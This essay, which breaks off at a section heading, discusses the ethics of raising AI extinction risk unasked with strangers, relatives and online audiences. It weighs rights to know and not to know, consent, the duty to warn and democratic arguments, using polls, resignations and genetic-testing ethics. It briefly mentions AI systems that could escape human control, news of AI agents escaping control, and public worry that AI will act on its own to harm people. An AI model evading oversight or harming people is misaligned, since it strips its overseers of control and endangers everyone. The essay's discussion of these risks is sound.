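# The ethics of raising AI risk with people who have not asked about it

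## Who raises AI risk unasked, and why it became a moral question

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is one kind of existential risk, or x-risk, which is any risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. Some people who take advanced AI risk seriously build or study AI systems for a living, and many more have only read about it. Most of them eventually have to decide whether to raise it with someone who has never mentioned it. Unsolicited telling means raising advanced AI risk with a person who has neither asked about it nor signalled a wish to hear about it. The moral question is when, if ever, this is right, and how it should be done.

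### The claim and its disputed size

Rosenfeld, in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, explains the worry for readers new to it. Engineers train a large neural network on enormous amounts of data rather than designing it part by part, as they would a bridge. They can shape the result without fully understanding it, so nobody can predict with confidence how a model will behave in a new situation. No one yet knows how to make sure that a system smarter than its makers will follow their goals. If such a system had other goals and could escape control, people might lose their say over the future, or die. The common usage of "doom" is broader. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, for example, includes people using powerful AI to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks.

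P(doom), written in the mathematical notation for a probability, is a person's own estimate of how likely AI is to lead to such a catastrophe. It is a judgment, since there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. Axios lists some well-known estimates: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field; as much as 20% from Elon Musk; and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's wording could include outcomes short of extinction. Axios describes Hinton's figure as the chance of human extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe. Anyone who repeats such a number to a friend should probably know which outcome it covers and over what period.

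According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in academia and industry say there is no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, and think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper cites no survey for "most", and a researcher could deny that the danger is imminent while still worrying about later decades. On the other side, a handful of estimates from famous people is not a survey of the field either. Rosenfeld, who is worried enough to work on the problem full time, tells readers that these views are "not mainstream" and guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst outcomes. So a person who says "we might all die" at dinner is passing on a contested judgment, and is in a different moral position from a doctor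 reporting a test result.

### Where the telling happens

The simplest case is raising AI risk with a stranger in passing. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI systems can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that it had taken him some time to learn how to discuss extinction with people outside the field, who had no use for its jargon. The breakthrough came from conversations in bars, airports and Ubers, where he would introduce himself as an AI researcher, say what was on his mind, and get to "I think we might all die." He said people are usually happy to talk, and that they are astonished and demand to hear more. This is his own impression, and some of them may only have been polite. An Uber driver also cannot walk away. The speaker doesn't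 know what the stranger is going through that week and won't be there the next morning, though the stranger also has little reason to take the speaker's word for anything.

The ethics are different with a friend or relative. Rosenfeld, a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds work on AI risk, went home for Passover in 2026 feeling that it had become too strange to hold normal conversations with loved ones and leave the subject out. This led to a long letter to family and friends, in which Rosenfeld admits to having been unsure "whether it would even be a good thing for people to read", and gives as one motive that it felt "strange, and lonely" to hold such views in silence. That motive complicates the ethics, because part of the benefit of telling goes to the teller. Writing a letter helps, however, because readers can put it down, come back to it or never finish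 it. Rosenfeld also uses the space to describe the possible benefits of AI, acknowledge that readers may feel overwhelmed and suggest where they might learn more. Relatives tend to believe people they love for reasons unconnected with the evidence, but they can also call the writer later with questions.

At a group occasion such as a holiday meal, a person who brings up AI risk also chooses for everyone else at the table. A cousin may be eager to hear about it while an aunt would rather not, and the aunt cannot easily leave. One person who replied online to Rosenfeld's letter confessed to having "ruined Greek Easter recently".

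Warnings about AI risk also reach a mass audience through online feeds. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, by The Philadelphia Inquirer's count. It also paid established creators, and one episode it sponsored of the popular science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million views. Most of those viewers presumably came for the science programme. A speaker on video cannot see that a viewer is upset and change course, as Ladish can in a bar. But viewers can leave more easily than the aunt can, because scrolling away offends no one.

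### What it means not to have asked

People who have not asked differ as much as the settings do. Some are uninterested; they may know of the claim and prefer to think about other things. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a national poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. "Don't care" slightly overstates this result, since a person can put rent and health care first and still care about AI. But the poll does show that many people who say nothing about AI risk already know the basic idea.

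Others are unprepared. They may well want to know, but they currently lack readiness, which is the ability to take in the claim and cope with it. Readiness depends on attention, background knowledge, emotional state and time, so the same person can be ready on Sunday afternoon but not on Monday at a hospital bedside. Still others have heard the claim and declined to hear more. A speaker who continues anyway overrides their refusal, whereas with the uninterested and the unprepared the speaker is guessing what they would say if asked. These groups may look alike to an observer, because none of them is talking about AI.

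### From a forum question to a mass event

For most of its history, AI risk was a private worry within a small community. Over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That strategy did not require anyone to raise the subject with strangers. The people who asked whether doing so was ethical were mostly individuals who were preoccupied with the problem and had nobody nearby to discuss it with. One of them asked on an internet forum whether it is wrong to "doom speak to strangers" and whether it would be better to claim to be "mildly concerned", while admitting that claiming to be fine would be a lie. At least one reply challenged the idea that ordinary people need to care. The thread combined two questions that are worth separating, whether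 to speak at all and how frank to be after starting.

Meanwhile, more people had already heard of the idea. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tracks awareness of the subject, has asked samples of 300 American adults to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counts anyone who lists AI, robots or computers without prompting as aware. The share was 7% in the first survey, 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest, which followed a summer of news about AI agents escaping control. The organisation calls the method rough and says that not every participant takes the questions seriously, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. The test also misses people who have heard of the danger but list three others they think more likely, such as nuclear war, a pandemic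 and an asteroid strike.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a short series of posts on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that the warning reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million views, and by 13 September the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the figure at 169 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. Earlier warnings still drew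 far fewer views. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and that a February 2026 warning by Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic, drew roughly one million in its first 48 hours.

The post became harder to dismiss when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions, replied in public that Coxon was correct. Newport quotes the reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's "by the end of the decade". Within about two days, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

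Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was any better than earlier ones and points to its timing instead. Opposition to data centres had grown through 2026, making the public more willing to think badly of AI companies. Lichtenberg also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible just because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are evidence of how people heard about the risk rather than evidence about the risk itself. People heard about it suddenly, in a few lines, from someone they didn't know. Some heard from the country singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Critics quickly charged that the post spread fear without giving anyone a way to act on it.

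Polls from the following weeks found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Coxon cannot be credited with all of this worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were already concerned about this in 2023, and that the figures have since risen to 61% among liberals and slipped to 44% among conservatives. Yet around 2023, only slightly more than a tenth of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents brought up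 AI unprompted. Many people seem to say they are worried when a pollster raises the idea, but otherwise do not dwell on it.

By late November the subject had become ordinary enough for holiday advice. In *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*, the journalists Roose and Newton (2026) discussed how to have a productive, fact-based conversation when AI comes up at a family gathering. They addressed AI in general, not only its risks, but they assumed that somebody at the table would raise it.

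### What a friend's words now add

A friend who mentions AI risk is therefore less often the first source of the news than in 2022, and sometimes the other person raises the subject first. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, describes a group chat of reporters, none of whom write about technology, in which an arts and culture journalist asked for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". The journalist had invited an answer to that message, but the others in the chat had not.

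The change affects the moral question in conflicting ways. If the listener has already seen the claim, the speaker is less likely to be the one who breaks the news, but also less likely to tell them anything new. Silence is now slightly better evidence that a person doesn't want to discuss the subject. Someone who saw the headlines in September and has not mentioned them since may have chosen not to, though they may equally be waiting for someone they trust to ask. Many people have still only half heard the claim. They may have scrolled past a frightening post, but first take the news seriously when a sister who has read the arguments says she believes them.

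There are three positions on what the sister should do. The first is that she should tell people whether or not they ask, because the danger concerns them and they may be able to help reduce it. The second is that she should wait until somebody asks and leave everyone else in peace. The third is that she should ask whether the other person wants to talk about it and then practise pacing, which means giving the information in steps and using the listener's responses to decide whether and how fast to go on.

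## The case for telling people whether or not they ask

The sister who speaks up unasked might defend herself by saying that her relatives have a right to know, that they never agreed to the danger, that she has a duty to warn them, that they deserve a say in what happens, or that keeping quiet would mislead them. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and some require saying more than others.

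*Open letter to doomers*, a forum post, takes one of the strongest positions. It argues that nobody can make advanced AI safe and that the only remedy is to persuade enough people to stop it. Because nobody knows how many people that would take, or which ones, it concludes that the safest course would be to make everyone on Earth aware of the danger. One commenter is more selective, and brings up an AI takeover when people are already discussing AI but considering only less extreme effects, such as those on the economy. This is still unsolicited, but it doesn't require changing the subject.

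### The right to know

Otto Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes a study in which 500 American and Dutch adults read or watched a news item about AI and human extinction. Alexia Georgiadis, who wrote the study for the Existential Risk Observatory, asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause extinction in the next century, and counted a higher estimate as a success. A commenter who was planning a similar project objected, not wanting success to mean that more people "now have a new nightmare to stress them out".

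The answer came from someone at the Observatory who wrote of "our information", almost certainly its founder, Barten. Barten thought some distress was unavoidable, but had not heard of anyone who was very stressed afterwards. Barten had first learned of the risk at a talk by the researcher Anders Sandberg. The news had been stressful at times, but it had led to work Barten found meaningful, and Barten had never regretted hearing it. Barten knew nobody who wished they had not heard about climate change in the nineties, and thought many would have been very angry if someone had deliberately kept it from them. Barten concluded that people have "a right to know" and that others should not decide for them what is good or bad to be aware of.

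The argument has three premises: the danger concerns people's own lives, adults are entitled to decide what they should know about their own lives, and anyone who keeps quiet to protect them takes that decision away from them. The conclusion is that those who know about the danger should tell them.

Barten's experience is weak evidence of how the aunt at the holiday table would react. People generally choose to attend talks, and Barten later made a career of the subject. Someone who heard the same news over dinner and could do nothing with it might remember it differently. The climate comparison has a similar weakness, because a campaigner's acquaintances are not a random sample.

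The argument also has a gap, because a right to know something normally means that others may not hide it, and seldom that they must volunteer it. Citizens have a right to read court records, but the clerk doesn't have to contact them and tell them what the records contain. Barten's acquaintances would have been angry about deliberate concealment, but a sister who doesn't bring up a widely reported claim is hardly concealing it.

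The natural reply is that people can only look up what they have heard of. This reply was strong in early 2023, when more than 90% of the Observatory's respondents did not bring up AI unprompted. Many more people now bring it up, so the reply applies to fewer people. Medical ethics also includes the claim that people have a right not to know, meaning that they may refuse information about their own prospects. Barten's principle seems to support this right as well, because if others should not decide for the aunt, neither should the sister.

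### Consent to the danger

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. But the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI model might put at risk.

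Häggström asks for AI developers to get collective consent by democratic means, because he thinks requiring everyone's informed consent, as a surgeon requires a patient's, does not work. If every person could veto a project that affected them, nobody could ever build anything large. Without that veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that "informed consent" is then the wrong name. Collective consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. By Häggström's account, neither condition was met in August 2025.

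Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same complaint in Fortune (2026). He said that governments were letting companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, and called this "a total dereliction of duty". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also objects that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". The statement it announced calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans, until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

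All of these demands are addressed to companies and governments. To apply to the sister, the argument must add that people cannot consent or object to a risk they have not heard of, that the developers have little incentive to tell them, and that somebody else therefore must. Suppose one of the passengers in the taxi is asleep while the driver is revving the engine, and another passenger has noticed the bridge. It would be odd not to wake her on the ground that she had not asked.

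The comparison is good up to a point, but waking her makes sense mainly because three people shouting might stop the driver. It also matters that the taxi holds only a few people. Häggström gave up individual consent because it does not scale, and collective consent does not require every voter to be well informed. Newspapers and candidates could inform the electorate without anyone raising the subject with the aunt. One can reply that the electorate is made up of people like her, and that many of them never follow the news. Still, the consent argument gives a stronger reason to support public debate than to press the subject on any particular person.

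This argument also commits the speaker to accepting an unwelcome answer. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Häggström cites, would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. An informed aunt might agree with him. Häggström replies that she should know what she is agreeing to, since companies will release more than one model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 49%.

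### The duty to warn

A warning is a form of help, so a duty to warn should meet the usual conditions of a duty to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* gives one influential version of these conditions. A person has a duty to help when someone else risks a serious loss and the help is necessary to prevent it and likely to succeed, alone or together with other people's efforts. The burden on the helper must also be small, and smaller than the benefit the other person can expect. A duty to warn also requires credible grounds, because an unfounded fear about AI does not oblige anyone to share it.

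Extinction is plainly a serious loss, so the question is how likely it has to be. Häggström gives the example of releasing a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which makes the expected death toll 8,000. Häggström is unwilling to base a prohibition on this calculation alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström doesn't need the calculation anyway, because he judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages. A speaker who shares that judgment easily meets the condition, but one who puts the risk at one in a million probably shouldn't raise it with people who haven't asked.

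*Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence people should need to take a risk seriously, though they still need some credible evidence. Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks there is more than enough. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers do not. That is a fair question to someone who calls the idea absurd, but a listener who has read in The Philadelphia Inquirer that most experts see no scientific support for imminent danger can ask the same question back. When Soares added in the comments that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the danger is "really small", other readers pointed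 to informed sceptics who put it at about 1% or less.

Häggström would place the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show before release that the risk is small. This seems right for a company with a product. But if a company cannot show that its model is safe, that is a reason to hold the model back and not by itself a reason to tell a relative that she may die.

The hardest condition to meet is that the warning be useful. An aunt warned about advanced AI can't jump out of its way as she could with an oncoming car, but she might still use the news in her own life. arisAlexis (2025), in *To know or not to know*, suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world might travel now instead of later, declare their love, look after their health in case medicine advances quickly, and change how they invest. Most of this advice concerns upheaval in general. When a commenter brought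 up extinction, arisAlexis doubted that there was any value in knowing that one might die and can do nothing about it.

The aunt might also help to prevent the danger. The encyclopedia's conditions allow for help that works only in combination with other people's, and many voters together might stop a company even though one can't. But the benefit of telling her is spread over everyone, while only she is upset. As a purely hypothetical example, if one conversation lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a hundred billion, with eight billion lives at stake, it would save 0.08 of a life on average. That may well justify spoiling her evening, but it would not if the true figure were a thousand times smaller, or if the conversation only put her off the subject. Nobody knows the true figure, and Häggström was reluctant to rely on this kind of calculation.

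The condition about burden compares the other person's gain with the helper's burden, but leaves out any harm to the person being helped. That makes sense for pulling someone out of a river, because being rescued doesn't usually hurt, but hearing a warning can. A fair version of the duty should subtract the listener's distress from the listener's gain. Barten (2021), in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*, expected little distress, because the organisation had looked at social media responses to earlier articles about existential risk and found little sign of panic, depression or passivity. That is some reassurance about newspaper readers, but people who lie awake worrying don't necessarily post about it. The organisation also planned to leave out technical details to limit information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. The sister loses nothing by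 doing the same, since her aunt doesn't need to know how anyone would build a weapon.

Some philosophers deny any such general duty. Bernard Gert held that morality forbids causing harm but does not require people to prevent it, unless their profession or some other role does. On this view, it would be admirable but optional for the sister to warn her aunt. She might even need an excuse for doing so, because Gert's rules include one against causing pain or suffering. Jacob Coxon, who had trained the models in question, could more plausibly claim a duty that came with his job.

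In his early work, Peter Singer argued that people must prevent bad things from happening whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. A sister who applied this rule to warnings would spend most of her evenings warning people. According to the encyclopedia, most moral philosophers accept some duty to help, and Kant thought that everyone has a limited one. The sister could meet a limited duty by telling the people close to her once.

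### If the speaker is wrong

A speaker who meets these conditions may still be mistaken about the risk. False warnings also frighten people and can change what they do. arisAlexis tells readers who are still far from retirement that they will have no pension, and that there is no point in working overtime for a promotion five years away. Someone who acted on this and then reached 80 in a fairly ordinary world would have reason to complain.

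Warnings can also have worse effects. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a person connected with a violent attack in 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", and the messages don't show that anything on the server caused it. But speakers can't control how a listener acts on the claim that a few companies are about to kill everyone.

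It can be reasonable to warn someone about a danger that turns out not to exist. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they could not rule it out entirely. Physicists now know that it was impossible. Leaving wartime secrecy aside, suppose one of the three had told his sister about the risk. His warning would have been false but reasonable, since nobody knew then that it was false. The argument against telling her is that she could have done nothing except wait for the test.

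People who doubt the danger may also be glad to hear about it. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* reprints an endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan is sceptical that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but he admits that his doubt may be a failure of imagination and thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. The possibility of error is therefore a poor reason for the sister to say nothing, though it is a good reason to tell her aunt that experts disagree and to leave the aunt's pension alone.

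### A say in what happens

The forum thread on whether it is wrong to "doom speak to strangers" also produced an argument from democracy. One participant had asked why ordinary people should care about AI risk. The participant thought telling everyone about AIDS made sense because each person could take precautions, but that AI is more like nuclear war, which a few people work on full time, and alarming one's mother-in-law does not help those people.

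The original questioner gave several reasons. Creating a superintelligence is a grab for power, so people should get a say in it, or at least some idea of what their future holds. Artists can say what humanity should want from such a system as well as engineers can. Politicians will care more when voters do, and developers will find it harder to ignore a large share of humanity. The last, more personal reason was that it is dispiriting when nobody knows what one is talking about.

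*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, argues that "decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." In Britain, according to the post, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level and outnumbered all other voices by 8.7 to 1. The author concedes that the political science is discouraging. The most cited study of American policy, which covered nearly 1,800 policy questions over two decades, found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect. The author responds that votes outweigh money only when an issue gets wide public attention, so the public has to draw that attention to AI.

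It is hard to show that any particular law failed for lack of public awareness. SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, passed the legislature but was vetoed, and the veto fits three different explanations. Barten names low public awareness as a major reason such laws fail, and asks why anyone would solve a problem they do not see. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because requiring only annual reports did not look like a response to something that might kill everyone.

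Much of the public may also already agree with the campaigners. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with its call for a ban and 5% supported the status quo. Barten writes in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that even some people unaware of the danger support far-reaching regulation, such as a government-mandated pause. If so, the aunt may not need to hear about extinction to vote the way her niece hopes. The founder quoted above would begin with data centres or children's chatbots, because those move more people to act.

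But voting is not quite the same as having a say. A voter who opposes data centres because of her water bill has not yet given a view on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Soares argues that society will not stop a reckless race it does not know about. If the sister's reason for speaking is that her aunt deserves a say, she has to tell her aunt what is at stake and accept that her aunt may disagree. The questioner in the forum thread had a different aim, which was to get people to care as much as possible.

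### What silence suggests

People judge how serious a danger is partly by watching those who know about it. If the sister believes AI may kill everyone but chats about kitchen tiles all evening, her family may reasonably infer that there is nothing to worry about. Her silence would then give them a false impression, which she could correct by speaking.

Soares makes a similar argument in *A case for courage*, that more people should state what they believe about AI "loudly and often". Listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a sensible concern. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests could only bring themselves to suggest that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence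 might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares's other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for the book. The authors approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports less flattering results, including a low response rate from famous strangers and refusals to comment from most elected officials and most people who work in AI. The successes suggest that blunt talk about extinction repels fewer serious people than its advocates had feared. However, the people approached could ignore the request, and many did. The aunt at the table has no such option, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how she would react.

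One commenter agreed with Soares about shame but noted that the advice is about how to share concerns once a person has decided to share them, and was not convinced that people always should. Most of the essay does seem to be about how to speak. "Loudly and often" bears on whether to speak, but the reasons that follow are mostly about how to do it. In a footnote, Soares offers a quite restrained model of courage, in which the speaker tells a senator what they believe, says that the senator need not agree, and offers to discuss the reasons if the senator is ever interested.

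Another commenter warned against treating the danger as obvious to people who have never thought about it, since they may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. That commenter would state concerns plainly "when someone asks you", which doesn't cover telling people who haven't asked. Soares agreed that it is kind to consider what the listener already believes.

How much a family can infer from someone's silence also depends on what they know about that person. Rosenfeld's relatives presumably knew about Rosenfeld's work on AI risk, so years of saying nothing about it might well have reassured them. If the sister's family doesn't know she has read anything about AI, they can infer nothing from her conversation about tiles.

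She can also speak up without confronting anyone. The Future of Life Institute's statement was meant partly to show people who oppose a rush to superintelligence how many others do too, and the institute lists more than 71,000 signatures. The sister could add her name, or answer "I've been reading about AI, and it worries me" when somebody asks how she has been. Her aunt would then know that she takes the danger seriously, and could ask her about it or go back to the tiles.

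## The case for waiting until people ask

The sister could also believe the warning completely and still think that her aunt should be the one to bring it up. While she waits, she can still vote on AI, give money to a campaign, publish an article for anyone who chooses to open it, and answer honestly when asked for her opinion. She only gives up raising the subject with people who have shown no wish to hear about it.

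### News the listener cannot use

In 2022, one forum participant saw no point in alarming one's mother-in-law about AI risk, because they thought ordinary people could not reduce it by being careful. They saw nuclear war and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities in order to study them, the same way. They had no objection to recruiting more people to work on such problems, so a student choosing a career might be worth telling.

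Telling people about AI risk when they have not asked could do damage. arisAlexis, who leans towards informing people, worries that a public that feels powerless against a few secretive laboratories might revolt or vote "crazies into power". arisAlexis also thinks that whether to tell people depends on timing, since everyone would need to know about an upheaval due tomorrow but not about one fifty years away.

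Nuclear war is an odd example for the participant to use, because ordinary people who don't work on nuclear weapons have marched and voted over them for decades. AI policy is now an electoral issue too, so the mother-in-law can at least vote. This weakens the argument that telling her is useless, though perhaps by less than campaigners hope. In Jain's poll, most of the voters who thought extinction likely did not name AI as a top issue, so convincing someone of the danger may not change how they vote. The electoral argument is stronger for telling a relative who runs the local party branch than for telling a ten-year-old nephew, but even the conversation with the party organiser could usually wait a week.

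Some people also want to know the worst even when they can do nothing about it, while others would much rather not know, and doctors have long experience with both.

### The right not to know

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness that gradually damages movement, thinking and behaviour. A single faulty gene causes it, so the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Since 1993, healthy people have been able to learn from a direct genetic test, with near certainty, whether they will develop the disease, but no approved treatment slows it.

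In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) counted 9,407 predictive tests for the disease in Britain between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that only 17.4% of adults at 50% risk had taken one. Some of the others could not easily get to a clinic, and some did not know that a relative was ill, but fear of the answer also seems to matter. *1993–2014*, a study of testing at the University of Genoa, reports that the main reason applicants gave against the test was the difficulty of accepting a bad result.

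People may be keener to know when they can act. In *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma*, a Norwegian study of an inherited skin cancer risk, 126 of the 128 relatives eligible for a test took it. But those relatives had already contacted the clinic for help, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Knowing also had some value without a cure for the British Huntington's patients whose reasons were on record. Of these, 70.5% had wanted to reduce uncertainty, while only 9.6% mentioned hope of future treatment. The sister could therefore wrongly guess that her aunt wants to know, or that she doesn't.

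What people can do about a danger also changes. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the American drug regulator is reviewing what could become the first approved treatment to slow Huntington's. Someone who declined the test in 2010 might want it in 2028 if a treatment is available by then.

European law gives some protection to people who decline information about their health. *The best interests of the child and the return of results* quotes Article 10 of the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, under which their wishes not to be informed "shall be observed". National law may make exceptions in the patient's interest, for example when knowing about a predisposition would let them take effective preventive measures.

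The simplest argument for a right not to know is that unwanted news can hurt, though critics answer that the distress is often mild and brief. In *The right not to know* (2004), Andorno argues mainly from autonomy, since choosing not to know is a way of running one's own life. Laurie, replying to Andorno in *The Right Not to Know*, prefers to appeal to privacy, arguing that unwarranted news can intrude on a person's mind as a stranger can intrude on a home.

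The critics appeal to autonomy too. Harris and Keywood's *Ignorance, information and autonomy* (2001) argues that autonomy usually favours giving people information, since they cannot govern their own lives without crucial facts. Dive's *From a Right to a Preference* (2021) treats not wanting to know as only a preference, which doctors should weigh with other considerations.

Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, look for a compromise by separating the decision whether to receive information from the later decisions that would use it. A woman whose father had Huntington's can learn all about the disease and then refuse the test, because she would rather live with a 50% chance of having inherited it than risk finding out for certain that she has, which might stop her having the children she wants. Her refusal is informed, even though her later plans will be less so. A patient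 who hears only that "something has come up" in her results, and then stops the doctor from saying more, does not know what she is refusing. Davies and Savulescu conclude that people may turn down the details as long as they know roughly what the details are about.

By that standard the aunt is in a better position to refuse than she would have been in 2022. If she saw the headlines in September, she knows that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and she can reasonably choose not to hear more. If she missed them, she has not refused anything. Davies and Savulescu borrow John Stuart Mill's case of a traveller about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may seize him to warn him of the danger, but must then let him cross if he still wants to. The traveller has to hear at once, however, whereas the aunt can usually hear next week. The bystander also cannot ask whether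 the traveller wants to know about the danger, because, as Davies and Savulescu point out, the question itself would reveal it.

In its strict form, the right not to know probably does not cover a risk that everybody shares. Davies and Savulescu hold that the right binds doctors and researchers, and that a father who tells his daughter about his own Huntington's does not violate it, even though she learns something about her own odds. A sister who raises AI risk is much more like the father than the doctor. Andorno adds that nobody may presume the right on another person's behalf. People have to "activate" it by an explicit choice, and an aunt who has never mentioned AI has not done so.

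The sister also has only a disputed forecast about everyone to disclose, which is nothing like a test result. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* raises a similar problem about ambiguous medical findings. Such a finding is not yet knowledge, so a patient who wants to avoid it would need a right not to be informed rather than a right not to know. The distinction matters here because an uncertain forecast can spoil an evening as much as a certain one.

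It is also harder to remain ignorant of a risk that other people share. *The relative importance of undesirable truths* describes Francis and his son George, who may both have inherited the Huntington's gene. George wants to know and Francis does not, but if George tests positive then Francis has the gene too, and George could hardly hide the result. Everyone shares AI risk in this way, and newspapers cannot stop covering it for the sake of people who would rather not know.

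Fairness to others is a weak reason to press AI risk on a relative who has not asked about it. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, develops the argument that a patient's avoidable ignorance may burden other people. A citizen who refuses to hear about a common danger similarly leaves her neighbours to deal with it, but one person's refusal adds very little to their burden.

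The case for waiting is stronger if it relies on the reasons behind a "right not to know" without claiming that such a right exists. An aunt's peace of mind matters to her whether or not bioethicists would protect it, and a considerate niece gives weight to her aunt's preference not to hear about AI risk, even when it would be permissible to override it.

Geneticists have had to decide how much weight to give people's right not to know about a risk. In *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics*, de Wert, van El and colleagues (2025) consider whether to tell the relatives of patients who carry a harmful gene that they may also be at risk. They doubt that the right not to know should rule out telling relatives who haven't asked, because people who have never heard of the risk cannot decide whether to take a test. When the risk is high and the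 harm is serious and avoidable, they want professionals to take a more active approach, including contacting relatives directly. They advise caution when the risk is low or little can be done about it.

Extinction is the most serious harm possible, though the size of the risk is disputed. It is harder to say whether the harm is "avoidable", because humanity might be able to avoid it but the aunt cannot do so alone. If the sister applied the geneticists' advice to AI, she would probably be active in raising the risk with a senator and cautious about raising it with her aunt.

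### Friends and evangelists

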